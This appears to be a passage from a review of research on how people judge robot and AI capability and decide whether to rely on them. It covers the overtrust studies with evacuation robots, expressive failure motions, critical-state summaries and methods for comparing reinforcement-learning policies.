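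Counting hard and easy tasks separately prevents this mistake, and so does giving every robot the same tasks. The problem can also arise when someone else chooses the robot's tasks. If staff keep the difficult jobs for themselves, the robot will have a good record, and published success rates depend on which tasks the developer included. The game in Xie and colleagues' study showed the weather at both locations, so participants had the information they needed to correct for the drone's choices, but they had only five rounds to do it.

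The mistake would matter in the mapping task, where both locations had the same weather and a cautious drone could no longer avoid the rain. If the success rates from the first task had applied, an unskilled drone would have failed every time it rained. The researchers did not simulate the results of this task, so the study can't show how much worse participants would have done because of the mistake.

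On a scale from 0 to 1, people's estimates of the drone's capability changed less between searching and mapping (0.14), which both involved taking photographs in bad weather, than between searching and firefighting (0.17). Their estimates of its appetite for risk changed less between searching and firefighting (0.16), which both required it to weigh risk against reward, than between searching and mapping (0.22). These differences are small but statistically significant. They suggest that people hold separate beliefs about what a robot can do and what it is trying to do, and apply each where it seems relevant.

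Both beliefs also affected reliance. Participants who preferred risky options were more likely to leave the decision to a drone they thought also preferred risk, and cautious participants were less likely to leave it to such a drone. Reported trust predicted these decisions better when combined with beliefs about capability and intention than it did alone. People reported more trust when they thought another person was in control, but they did not hand over control significantly more often.

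### Human difficulty as a guide to machine difficulty

When people decide which tasks are hard for a machine, they often start from what is hard for a person. One of Soh and colleagues' participants had seen the robot fail to get around a stationary object, and concluded that it could not follow a moving one because that was harder. This reasoning works fairly well for judging people, as do the generalisations Rodney Brooks described, but the order of difficulty can be different for machines. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) compared people with an image classifier on ten pictures. The classifier had low confidence about two that people found fairly easy.

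The most direct experiments on this habit are about AI software, not robots. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied people's expectations of ChatGPT. They assume that a person estimates how difficult a task is for the AI by mixing two quantities:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the person judges the AI correctly. If λ is 1, they assume a task is difficult for the AI exactly when it is difficult for people.

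Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered just over 82% of the problems correctly, and it failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard.

On average, the 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it about a 90% chance of being right on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Another 222 people predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person. The most optimistic tenth of this group gave predictions very similar to those for ChatGPT, so the first group may have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is unusually good at maths.

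In the next part, 809 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. Their estimates rose more after a success on a problem that was hard for people, and fell more after a failure on one that was easy for people. This difficulty shouldn't matter if ChatGPT's failures are unrelated to how hard problems are for people. The results imply that for two problems whose difficulty differed by 50 percentage points, the revisions would differ by about 8 points after a success and 4 after a failure.

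The reasoning behind these revisions is sound when difficulty is the same for everyone. Weak students rarely solve hard problems and strong students rarely fail easy ones, so a success is better evidence of ability when the problem is hard, and a failure is better evidence of weakness when it is easy. People go wrong when they apply the human order of difficulty to a system that doesn't follow it. Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. When two answers were equally unhelpful, the one less like what a person would expect reduced people's trust and later use of the chatbot more.

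ChatGPT has changed a great deal since August 2023, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that newer models fail equally often on easy and hard problems. People also seem to predict an AI's choices from what they would choose themselves. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' average predictions of GPT-4o's choices were substantially closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices. This experiment also tested software, but the same habit could lead people to misjudge how much risk a robot will take.

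### Do errors on easy tasks make people use a tool less?

A change in someone's estimate doesn't necessarily change what they do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a preregistered experiment (they published their hypotheses before collecting the data). The 577 participants watched a generative AI tool, not a robot, turn written instructions into ten diagrams of varying complexity. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

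Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. If they got it to produce the right diagram, they earned $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best bid is what the chance is worth to the bidder. Someone who expects to succeed 60% of the time, and doesn't mind the risk or the effort, should bid $0.30.

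Average bids fell as the number of errors rose, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The researchers had also predicted that errors on easy diagrams would reduce bids more than errors on hard ones, but the results did not support this. Participants bid an average of $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.161). Nor did difficulty matter more after several errors than after one.

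The experiment's other results were mixed. Easy errors had a significantly worse effect than hard ones on participants' questionnaire answers about how useful they expected AI to be (*p* = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors if it is clear, and this one was fairly easy to spot because it followed the complexity of the diagrams.

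The two experiments are compatible. Dreyfuss and Raux showed people one result and asked for a probability, so participants had to guess how ChatGPT would do on everything else. Anthis and colleagues showed ten results and measured how much people would pay. Their main comparison also averages the bids over diagrams of different difficulty. A participant who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would barely change the average. They designed the experiment to detect differences of about $0.05, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

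## What people conclude from watching a robot fail

Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study would pay less to use the diagram tool the more errors they saw it make. Failures don't always reduce reliance, however. In an experiment at Georgia Tech, nearly everyone followed a guide robot during a simulated fire, including people who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. These participants met a real robot, while most follow-up experiments took place on a screen.

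### A guide robot that had just got lost

Paul Robinette and colleagues reported the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), describes the procedure. The 42 volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the experiment's purpose. Each followed a robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers made it enter the wrong room and circle twice before going to the right one.

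The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through had exit signs and was in another direction.

All 26 volunteers in the main comparison followed the robot, including the half who had seen it get lost. The other 16 took part in exploratory versions with different failures. Several people saw the robot stop moving on the way to the conference room and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. In another version, it pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way. Some people still followed its directions, and most did not take the safe way out, which was the way they had come in.

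In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reported that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stayed with it, as did all 13 who had not. The two counts of people who followed or stayed differ by one. The groups are so small that a moderate effect of seeing the robot fail could go undetected. If one in five people who had seen the robot get lost would refuse to follow it, a group of 13 such people would contain no refusers about 5% of the time.

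Also, some of the people who followed the robot may not have over-trusted it. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, so heading for a different exit was not absurd. The people who went towards the dark room are the clearest case of over-trust, because they could see no way out there.

### Why people followed it

Most participants said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) report that several said the illuminated sign on the robot made it seem more legitimate. Wagner and colleagues add that many had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. When the researchers asked whether they trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they did. These people seem to have inferred their opinion from what they had just done, so their answers are poor evidence of what they believed when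 they opened the door.

The researchers at first suggested that people under time pressure had come to see the robot as an authority figure. Wagner and colleagues later considered whether trust was involved at all. People in emergencies often become passive and accept instructions, and someone who sees only one way out is not choosing between the robot and an alternative.

Participants may also have been relying on the experimenters, since people in a university study could assume that nobody would let them walk into a real fire. Several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Participants who found the scenario realistic also followed the robot, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but it is hard to rule out because ethics rules prevent researchers from putting people in real danger.

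Booth and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing people who had not met an experimenter. They put a small wheeled robot outside locked student residences at Harvard, where a hidden operator had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only three of 16 people who were alone let it in. When the robot carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery, 16 of 21 did. Groups were more willing than individuals, and 10 of 14 let the robot in even without the cookies and the delivery claim.

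Fifteen of the individuals and groups mentioned that the robot might be a bomb or a similar threat, and 13 of them had helped it. Some may have thought of this only when an interviewer later asked about their concerns. Nobody saw the robot fail, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a failure. But it suggests that appearing to have a job strongly affects whether people do what a robot asks, which fits what the evacuation participants said about the sign.

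### A lower opinion with the same behaviour

The evacuation experiment can't establish that people rely on robots they have stopped trusting, although it is often cited as proof, because it did not measure participants' opinion of the robot just before the alarm. Online experiments by the same group provide better evidence, including those in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017). Participants chose whether to have a robot guide them out of a virtual maze. They then chose again for a second maze, in which the robot guided them as well or as badly as before.

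In one version, participants could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. After a bad first round, they reported less trust in the robot, but the share who chose to follow it again fell by only 30%. In another version, participants were asked to imagine an emergency that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. Here, the share fell by 50%, roughly in line with the trust they reported.

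People who kept using a robot they distrusted explained in their comments that they thought bad guidance was better than none. Suppose someone believes the robot has an 80% chance of finding the exit in time, and gives themselves a 25% chance without it. If a bad round halves their estimate for the robot to 40%, following it is still the better option. They will stop following it only when they think they have a better chance without it.

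Someone who has seen a robot arm drop a cup may think less of it and still leave it to clear the table, because they have a meeting to attend. A company that wants people to stop using a faulty robot therefore needs to give them another way to do the job, as well as tell them about the fault.

People also have to notice an alternative before they stop following a robot that has failed. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an evacuation in which an animated crowd went one way and the robot pointed another. After the robot had made mistakes, about 78% of participants followed the crowd, which was much more visible than the exit sign that many people at Georgia Tech had missed. Participants were more likely to follow the robot when it gave explanations.

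Simulations may nevertheless be a poor guide to what people do in a real building. Before the smoke experiment, the Georgia Tech group ran an online version in which the robot got lost on the way to a meeting room and then offered to lead people out of a simulated office. Both reported trust and the number of people who followed the robot fell sharply. The researchers expected the same result with the real robot but did not find it.

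More recent work confirms that people readily follow a real guide robot. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm while people were taking part in what seemed to be a different experiment. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed. The study involved 112 people and compared individuals with groups, and one robot design with another. It supports the finding that people follow a robot's guidance in emergencies, but not the more surprising finding that an earlier failure makes no difference.

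People also carry out unusual requests from faulty robots when there is no emergency. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which participants did so after the robot had made errors. According to Booth and colleagues, those participants were less willing to do things they could not undo, and none did anything that breached digital privacy.

### Early and late failures

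A robot that fails once in four attempts at a task may fail on the first attempt or the last. If its success rate is constant, the order is irrelevant to estimating it. The formula used for the vase clips gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%, for three successes and one failure in any order. But capability can change, for example when the light fades or a developer retrains the policy. Recent attempts are then better evidence than old ones, so it makes sense to give a late failure more weight.

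Measuring how people weigh early and late failures is difficult because most studies ask about trust only once. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) calls this a snapshot view that misses how trust changes from moment to moment. For example, if one person sees a robot fail at the beginning of a session and another sees it fail at the end, asking each to rate their trust from 1 to 7 at five points could show changes that a single rating would miss.

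| When the robot fails | 1st rating | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Final rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| At the end | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.0 |

The late failure seems to have done more damage if we compare final ratings, but the early failure seems worse if we compare averages. If both people take over from the robot whenever their trust is below 4, the first person does so for two of the five periods and the second for only one. A questionnaire at the end would miss most of the effect of the early failure.

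In an experiment reported in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised a real robot from a distance and could change how much of the driving they left to it. Early drops in reliability reduced their trust during the run, but the usual measurement afterwards did not show the loss. Trust was also slow to follow changes in the robot's performance. A supervisor whose trust changes this slowly will keep intervening for a while after a robot has recovered, and may be slow to step in when a reliable robot starts to fail.

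When the robot in this experiment displayed how confident it was, people changed how they divided the driving with it, independently of how much they trusted it. Opinion and behaviour had also differed in the mazes, but there people's opinions had changed more than their behaviour. If the displayed confidence is accurate, showing it may get people to take over at the right moments without first correcting their general view of the robot.

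An earlier experiment by the same group suggests another reason why trust doesn't fully reflect how a robot performed. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) found that drops in reliability affected participants' trust, their ratings of their own performance, and when and how often they switched between levels of autonomy. But their trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. Someone who spends a session rescuing a robot may remember the rescues better than how many times it failed.

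These results fit Chen and colleagues' explanation of why early successes with bottles mattered, but they don't establish that early events generally count for more. The severity of a failure matters as well as its timing. *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* (2018), which used an interactive storyboard about a home robot, started from the hypothesis that severity and timing may have different effects. If a robot spills water at the start and floods the kitchen at the end, an experiment can't show whether the flood had a larger effect because it came later or because it was more severe.

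The 2026 experiment with videos of staged failures by a real arm used bets instead of trust ratings. After each video, participants bet on either the robot's next attempt or a fair coin, and lost $2 if they bet wrongly. A success right after a failure affected perceived reliability as much as a success that didn't follow a failure, so people apparently gave the robot full credit for recovering. But a single bet shows only whether someone thinks the robot is more or less than 50% likely to succeed. An observer whose estimate fell from 95% to 60% would still bet on the robot, though they might no longer want it to carry a vase.

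Measuring trust frequently could distinguish a brief loss of trust from a lasting one. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), participants direct a robot arm that sorts cargo aboard a simulated International Space Station. The arm's performance changes from trial to trial, and participants can move a slider at any time to rate their trust in it.

### What a bare failure leaves open

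Even someone who remembers every failure correctly may draw the wrong conclusion, because seeing a failure isn't enough to know its cause. Suppose the arm closes its gripper around the vase, stays still for a few seconds and lets go. The person at the table can see that the vase hasn't moved, but what they should expect next depends on what went wrong.

| Possible explanation | What it implies about other objects | What might help |
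|---|---|---|
| Goal: the arm was only measuring the vase | Nothing about whether it can carry them | Asking it to carry the vase |
| Perception: the camera misjudged the clear glass | Other clear objects may cause trouble | Better lighting |
| Strength: the vase is too heavy | Anything as heavy will cause trouble | Pouring out the water |
| Plan: the software found no path past a lamp | Anything on the same route may cause trouble | Moving the lamp |

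An observer who thinks the arm is too weak may stop giving it heavy objects, when moving the lamp would have solved the problem. Another who saw the same failure may conclude that the arm can't handle glass and carry all the glasses themselves. Both will underestimate what the arm can do.

### Acting out what the robot was trying to do

In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) developed a way for a robot to show both what it was attempting and why it could not do it. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps hold of it and raises its elbow, as a person might while straining. The method covers tasks in which the robot's hand gets stuck at some point.

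The program needs to know where the hand got stuck, *x*f, and where it should have gone, *x*d. It then looks for a movement ξ of the rest of the robot that resembles the movement the hand could not make. It does this by minimising

*c*(ξ) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξ*t*+1 − ξ*t*‖²

while keeping the hand at *x*f and avoiding collisions. The sum makes large jumps between one moment and the next expensive, so the movement comes out smooth, and λ sets how much this matters. The cost *c* is low if the elbow, shoulder and base move in the direction in which the hand should have gone. For each of these body points, the program calculates

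*d* = −‖*v*₁‖ ‖*v*₂‖ (cos θ)^*k*

and adds up the results. Here *v*₁ is the movement of the body point, *v*₂ is the missing movement of the hand, and θ is the angle between them. A larger movement lowers the cost and is easier to see, but it has to point the right way. The exponent *k* controls the balance between the two.

For example, suppose the hand should have gone straight up. The elbow can rise 20 cm vertically or move 30 cm diagonally, at 45 degrees to the vertical. With *k* = 1, the diagonal movement scores 30 × 0.71 = 21.2 and the vertical one scores 20, so the program selects the diagonal movement although it looks less like lifting. With *k* = 3, the diagonal movement scores 30 × 0.35 = 10.6, so the program selects the vertical one. (These scores leave out the length of *v*₂, which is the same for both, and the minus sign, so higher is better.) Kwon and colleagues saw this problem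 with *k* = 1, when the robot exaggerated its lifting motion and twisted its elbow inwards.

They also tried copying how each joint or body point would have moved in a successful attempt, but the results were confusing. Copying the joints made the elbow go down when the robot was trying to lift a cup, and copying the body points made the robot swing left when it was trying to push a shelf. Using the rest of the body to imitate the hand worked for all five tasks they tested. The calculation takes about half a second if the robot's base stays still and a few seconds if it moves, so a robot could do it after getting stuck.

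Two preliminary studies with 60 people each determined the timing of the robot's movements. Participants preferred a quick attempt followed by a slower return, and found the goal and the cause of the failure clearer when the robot made the attempt three times.

### Comparison with repeated failure

For the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. Each saw one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup that was too heavy, opening a locked cabinet or pushing a shelf that would not move. Half saw the expressive movement. The other half saw a movement generated by the best existing automatic method, in which the robot approached, got stuck, backed away and returned, also three times and at the same speeds.

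The expressive movement helped participants most in identifying the robot's goal. When they ranked four possible goals, 95% put the right one first after seeing the expressive movement, compared with 60% after seeing the repeated failure. The difference was largest when the robot was trying to push something, because a robot that touches a shelf and backs away could have many different goals. When a robot reaches for a cup, it is fairly obvious that it is trying to pick the cup up, even without the expressive movement.

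The cause was harder to recognise. Participants ranked five explanations, including a mechanical or software fault, not knowing how to do the task and waiting for permission. With the expressive movement, the average rank of the right explanation improved from 3.02 to 1.98, which is still only about second place, perhaps partly because another option, that the robot was not strong enough, was nearly equivalent. A heavy cup and a weak arm produce the same movement, and the method is not designed to distinguish them. When participants answered in their own words, they also described both the goal and the cause correctly more often after the expressive movement.

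Participants then saw the other version and compared the two robots. They considered the expressive one more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to help it and to work with it in future. They also found it more like an animated character. Both robots had failed at the same task, so the higher ratings don't reflect any difference in capability. People may have valued knowing what was wrong, or they may have enjoyed the performance. Comparing the robots directly probably also made the difference in ratings larger than it would have been if each person had rated only one.

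Kwon and colleagues hoped that people who understood a failure would judge the robot's capability at other tasks more accurately, but they did not test this. They could have asked participants whether the robot would manage a lighter cup. Someone who had recognised that the first cup was too heavy should say yes, while someone who blamed a software crash would have little basis for an answer. Without such a question, it remains possible that expressive failures increase trust in a robot without helping people judge when to rely on it.

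The method can't express failures of grasping or perception, and it requires the robot to detect that its hand is stuck and to have a record of where the hand was meant to go. A learned policy may not provide this information, and it can fail in ways that no fixed list of causes covers. If the arm's grip were slipping but it raised its elbow as though the vase were too heavy, the person at the table might pour out the water and ask it to try again.

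## Showing people the moments where a policy's choice matters most

A robot can act out why it is stuck only after it gets stuck, and by then it may have broken something. Sandy Huang and Anca Dragan, who also worked on the expressive failures, looked for a way to warn people before they put a robot to work. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing users how a policy acts in its critical states, the few situations in which some actions are much better than the rest. In both of the paper's experiments, participants judged simulated agents on a screen.

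Someone who watches a robot for an hour mostly sees moments that reveal little about what it can do. A robot arm can carry a vase across an open table along almost any path, but a small error when it closes its gripper around the neck can break the vase. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway with no other vehicles nearby. It can speed up or turn slightly without consequences, but if a car directly in front brakes hard, it has to slow down at once. A passenger who knows only that the car has driven a million miles without an accident can't tell which moments like this it still can't handle.

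### Picking out the critical states

Huang and colleagues give two definitions. The first uses the action value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the policy's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as it can. A state is critical if the best action's value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold *t*:

max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

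The second definition uses the probability *p* with which the policy picks each action. A state is critical if the entropy of these probabilities is below a threshold:

−Σ *p* ln *p* < *t*

Sequeira and Gervasio's measure of certainty in Frogger used the same sum, and a low value again means that the policy is certain.

In this invented example, a car can steer left, go straight or steer right. In the first situation, a slow car is just ahead and another is to the right.

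| Situation | Values of left, straight, right | Best minus average | Probabilities of left, straight, right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car just ahead | 90, 10, 5 | 55 | 96%, 2%, 2% | 0.20 |
| Empty road | 88, 90, 86 | 2 | 33%, 36%, 31% | 1.10 |

With a threshold of 20 for the values or 0.5 for the entropy, the first state is critical and the second is not.

The entropy definition works only if the policy has been trained to act randomly where the choice hardly matters. A policy that learns only to collect reward may settle on one action in every state, even on an empty road, and then every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards random actions, so that the policy acts decisively only where the choice matters. They still found the action values more reliable, because a policy can earn the reward for randomness by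 varying its commands without changing how the car moves. If the steering has a limit, for instance, all commands beyond the limit have the same effect, and the policy can choose among them at random.

### What a viewer can learn from the policy's mistakes

The method assumes that viewers know the task well enough to judge for themselves which states are critical. Suppose a self-driving car's critical states are a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk, and the car stops at all three. It doesn't need to stop at the empty crosswalk, so the policy has wrongly treated that state as critical. A viewer might conclude that the car has learned to stop for painted stripes, and might refuse to ride in it. Huang and colleagues consider the policy's mistake the least serious kind, but still a sign that it has learned something wrong about the task.

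The car's summary also doesn't show a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. If the policy ignores that state, the consequences could be much worse, but the viewer has to notice that no clip shows it. A viewer who notices could still use the car and be ready to brake when someone steps off the kerb.

A wrong action is the easiest mistake to see. If a car speeds up towards a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the viewer doesn't have to infer anything.

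Huang and colleagues conclude from this that supervisors should leave the robot alone in states they consider unimportant, and in critical states where they have already seen it act correctly. They should take control in critical states that the summary left out. Without the summary, supervisors can't tell which critical states the robot will handle.

### Six ways to introduce a Pong player

The first experiment used Pong to test how people react to each kind of mistake. In Pong, two players hit a ball to each other with paddles, and a state is critical when the ball has almost reached the player's own paddle. The researchers recruited 72 people online and divided them into six groups. Five groups each saw one set of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, two included a state that was not critical or only weakly so,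 and one showed a wrong move. The sixth group read only that the policy wins in 95% of cases.

Participants rated how much they trusted the policy, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help. All three ratings were significantly worse with the wrong move than with the correct set. Leaving out a critical state or adding unnecessary ones made no significant difference, even to participants' willingness to deploy the policy. Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong is so simple that participants assumed the policy would cope with situations they had not seen.

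Participants also looked at six game situations, two of them critical, and said whether they would take control. Those who had seen a set with a missing or unnecessary state tended to choose to take control more often in the critical situations than those who had seen the correct set, but the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.11). With only about 12 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

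Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still took control in a critical situation, even though they had watched the policy act correctly in a similar one. They may simply have been careful because a point was at stake, as Chen and colleagues' participants were with the wine glass.

### Two driving policies

The second experiment used two policies that the researchers had actually trained to steer a car past slower traffic in a simulator that shows the road from above. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed on average once every 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640, about 9% more often. Many crashes were unavoidable because the policies could steer but not brake. But the less trained policy also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle.

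The researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of each policy and kept the 10% that were most critical by action value. A program sorted these into ten groups of similar states, and one set of participants saw what the policy did in the most critical state of each group. A second set watched one minute of continuous driving by each policy, and a third saw each policy in randomly chosen states. All 60 participants judged both policies.

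Afterwards, participants looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would be to take control. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (*p* = 0.001). The other two groups' ratings did not differ significantly between the policies.

People who had seen critical states also tended to give the better policy higher ratings for trust and deployment, but these differences were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger support for using critical states to prepare a supervisor than for using them to decide whether to deploy a robot.

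Even the result for supervisors is inconclusive about when they would step in, because the analysis combined the answers for all seven critical situations, though the worse policy may have failed in only some of them. A participant who took control slightly more often everywhere would have produced the same result as one who did so only where the policy was about to crash. Participants who saw critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy. That is welcome with a good policy, but with the worse one it could mean leaving the car alone just before it fails. Because the experiment compared only two policies, the result may also depend on these particular summaries. At least two of the ten states for the worse policy were ones it had wrongly treated as critical, which may have revealed that it was the worse one.

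### What the policy's own estimates leave out

The method finds critical states from the policy's own value estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose a mattress unlike anything in training is lying in the lane, and the policy's values for left, straight and right are 89, 90 and 90. The gap between the best value and the average is only 0.3, so the summary includes no clip of the situation, even though the car drives into the mattress. If the values are instead 10, 10 and 90 and there is a wall on the right, the gap is 53 and the viewer may see the mistake. The summary can therefore reveal that a policy strongly prefers a wrong action, but it leaves out states where the policy wrongly rates all actions about the same.

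Even the swerve into the wall appears only if the car came across a mattress during the recording. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) removes this restriction for agents that play Atari games from images. Its program generates new game scenes that maximize the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values. In Kung Fu Master, it produced a scene with enemies approaching from both sides. But the program also relies on the agent's estimates, so it can't find a danger where the agent gives every action a similar value.

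Viewers also can't be sure why a state is missing. In the driving experiment, the 10% most critical time steps came to 1,000 per policy, and participants saw ten. A red light might be missing because the policy ignores red lights, or because another state in the same group scored slightly higher. The selection also produces ten clips even when a policy's estimates are nearly meaningless.

Huang and colleagues can't say whether people should trust a policy that performs very well but whose critical states make no sense to people. They suspect that such a policy would fail outside the situations it was trained on, and that people should not trust it. If that suspicion is wrong, showing critical states could lead people to reject a good robot because its priorities differ from theirs.

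### Two policies in the same situation

A company choosing between two robots would find it hard to compare them using separate summaries. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that two competent agents will often have the same critical states and act the same way in them. Their summaries will then look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer doesn't know what each agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

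The program looks for states in which the two agents choose different actions. One agent plays while the program checks at every step which action the other would choose. When their choices differ, the program lets the second agent play for a few steps, records the result, then returns to that state and resumes with the first. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed.

This produces far too many disagreements to show, so the program ranks them by how much the final states they lead to differ in value. It rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1 and adds the two agents' values for each final state. The difference between the two sums is the importance of the disagreement. The numbers below are invented.

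| Disagreement | Final state of agent A: value to A + value to B | Final state of agent B: value to A + value to B | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets across the river, B gets stuck | 0.9 + 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A overtakes on the left, B on the right | 0.7 + 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A drives fast, B keeps its distance | 0.9 + 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.9 | 0 |

The formula rightly gives little weight to which side to overtake on. But it gives no weight to the last disagreement, where the agents have different goals and each assigns a high value to its own result. A buyer who cares about safety would want to see a clip of that disagreement.

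In the first experiment, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger and had average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. One group watched separate clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the method the earlier Frogger study built on, and the other watched clips of disagreements. For all three pairs of agents, participants who saw the disagreements identified the better player significantly more often. Some who saw the separate clips rejected the best player because it seemed "very indecisive". Amitai and Amir trace this to one clip in which its frog jumped back and forth between logs.

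The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing disagreements, because the disagreement clips also showed both agents together on one screen, while the HIGHLIGHTS clips showed them in separate videos. A third condition showing both agents side by side in random situations would have been useful.

A second experiment asked 45 people how simulated cars differed in driving style, such as which car gave higher priority to keeping its distance. The disagreement clips had a clear advantage in only one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. The ranking formula may partly explain the weaker result, since these cars differed in their priorities and not simply in skill. Participants' confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods in either experiment.

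The same approach can help people judge whether retraining has improved a policy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this online with 280 people and a simulated agent that collects coloured balls and avoids lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software proposed a different policy that matched their corrections better. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. Some saw them on the board where they had given the corrections, some on a random board and some on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically.

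When an update made the agent worse on average over 18 boards, people who had seen the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, while people who had seen the original board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The original board is misleading because the corrections were about that board. In the control group, updates improved the agent's score on that board in 74% of cases, but improved its average score in only 65%. Similarly, someone who corrects how a robot arm handles one vase, and then checks the new policy with the same vase, could mistake an improvement on that vase for a general one.

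Participants were nevertheless about equally satisfied with both kinds of comparison (4.98 for the original board and 4.90 for the largest difference). Solomon and colleagues chose the boards by the agents' real scores rather than the agents' own estimates, which avoids the main weakness of critical states. They could do this because the game had a scoring rule and they could run both policies on any board. A scoring rule for a household robot is much harder to write. A board with a large difference can also make the worse policy look better, if that policy does very well there and slightly worse almost everywhere else.

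### Searching for a stated behaviour

A developer may already know which behaviour to look for, such as a car swerving. They can run the controller (the program that moves the robot) in many situations and keep the most extreme cases, but these may be irrelevant. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that swerves most when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. If the car will only drive in New York City, its developers would learn more from seeing a milder swerve to avoid a pedestrian.

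RoCUS therefore looks for situations that are likely to occur and also produce the behaviour. It gives each situation *x* a weight:

weight(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × exp(−(*b*(*x*) − *b*\*)² / (2σ²))

Here *p*(*x*) is how likely situation *x* is in the place where the robot will work, *b*(*x*) is the measured behaviour and *b*\* is the behaviour the developer asked for. A smaller σ makes the program match *b*(*x*) to *b*\* more closely. To find the strongest cases of a behaviour, the program first converts the measurements to a scale from 0 to 1 and sets *b*\* to 1.

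Suppose, with invented numbers, that the farm animal scores 0.95 for swerving and has a probability of 0.0001, while the pedestrian scores 0.80 and has a probability of 0.02. With σ = 0.1, the pedestrian's weight is about 31 times as large, so the developer will see far more pedestrians than farm animals. The program finds such situations by changing the current one slightly and running the robot in simulation. It usually moves to the new situation if the weight is higher, but sometimes accepts a lower weight so that it doesn't show only one kind of case.

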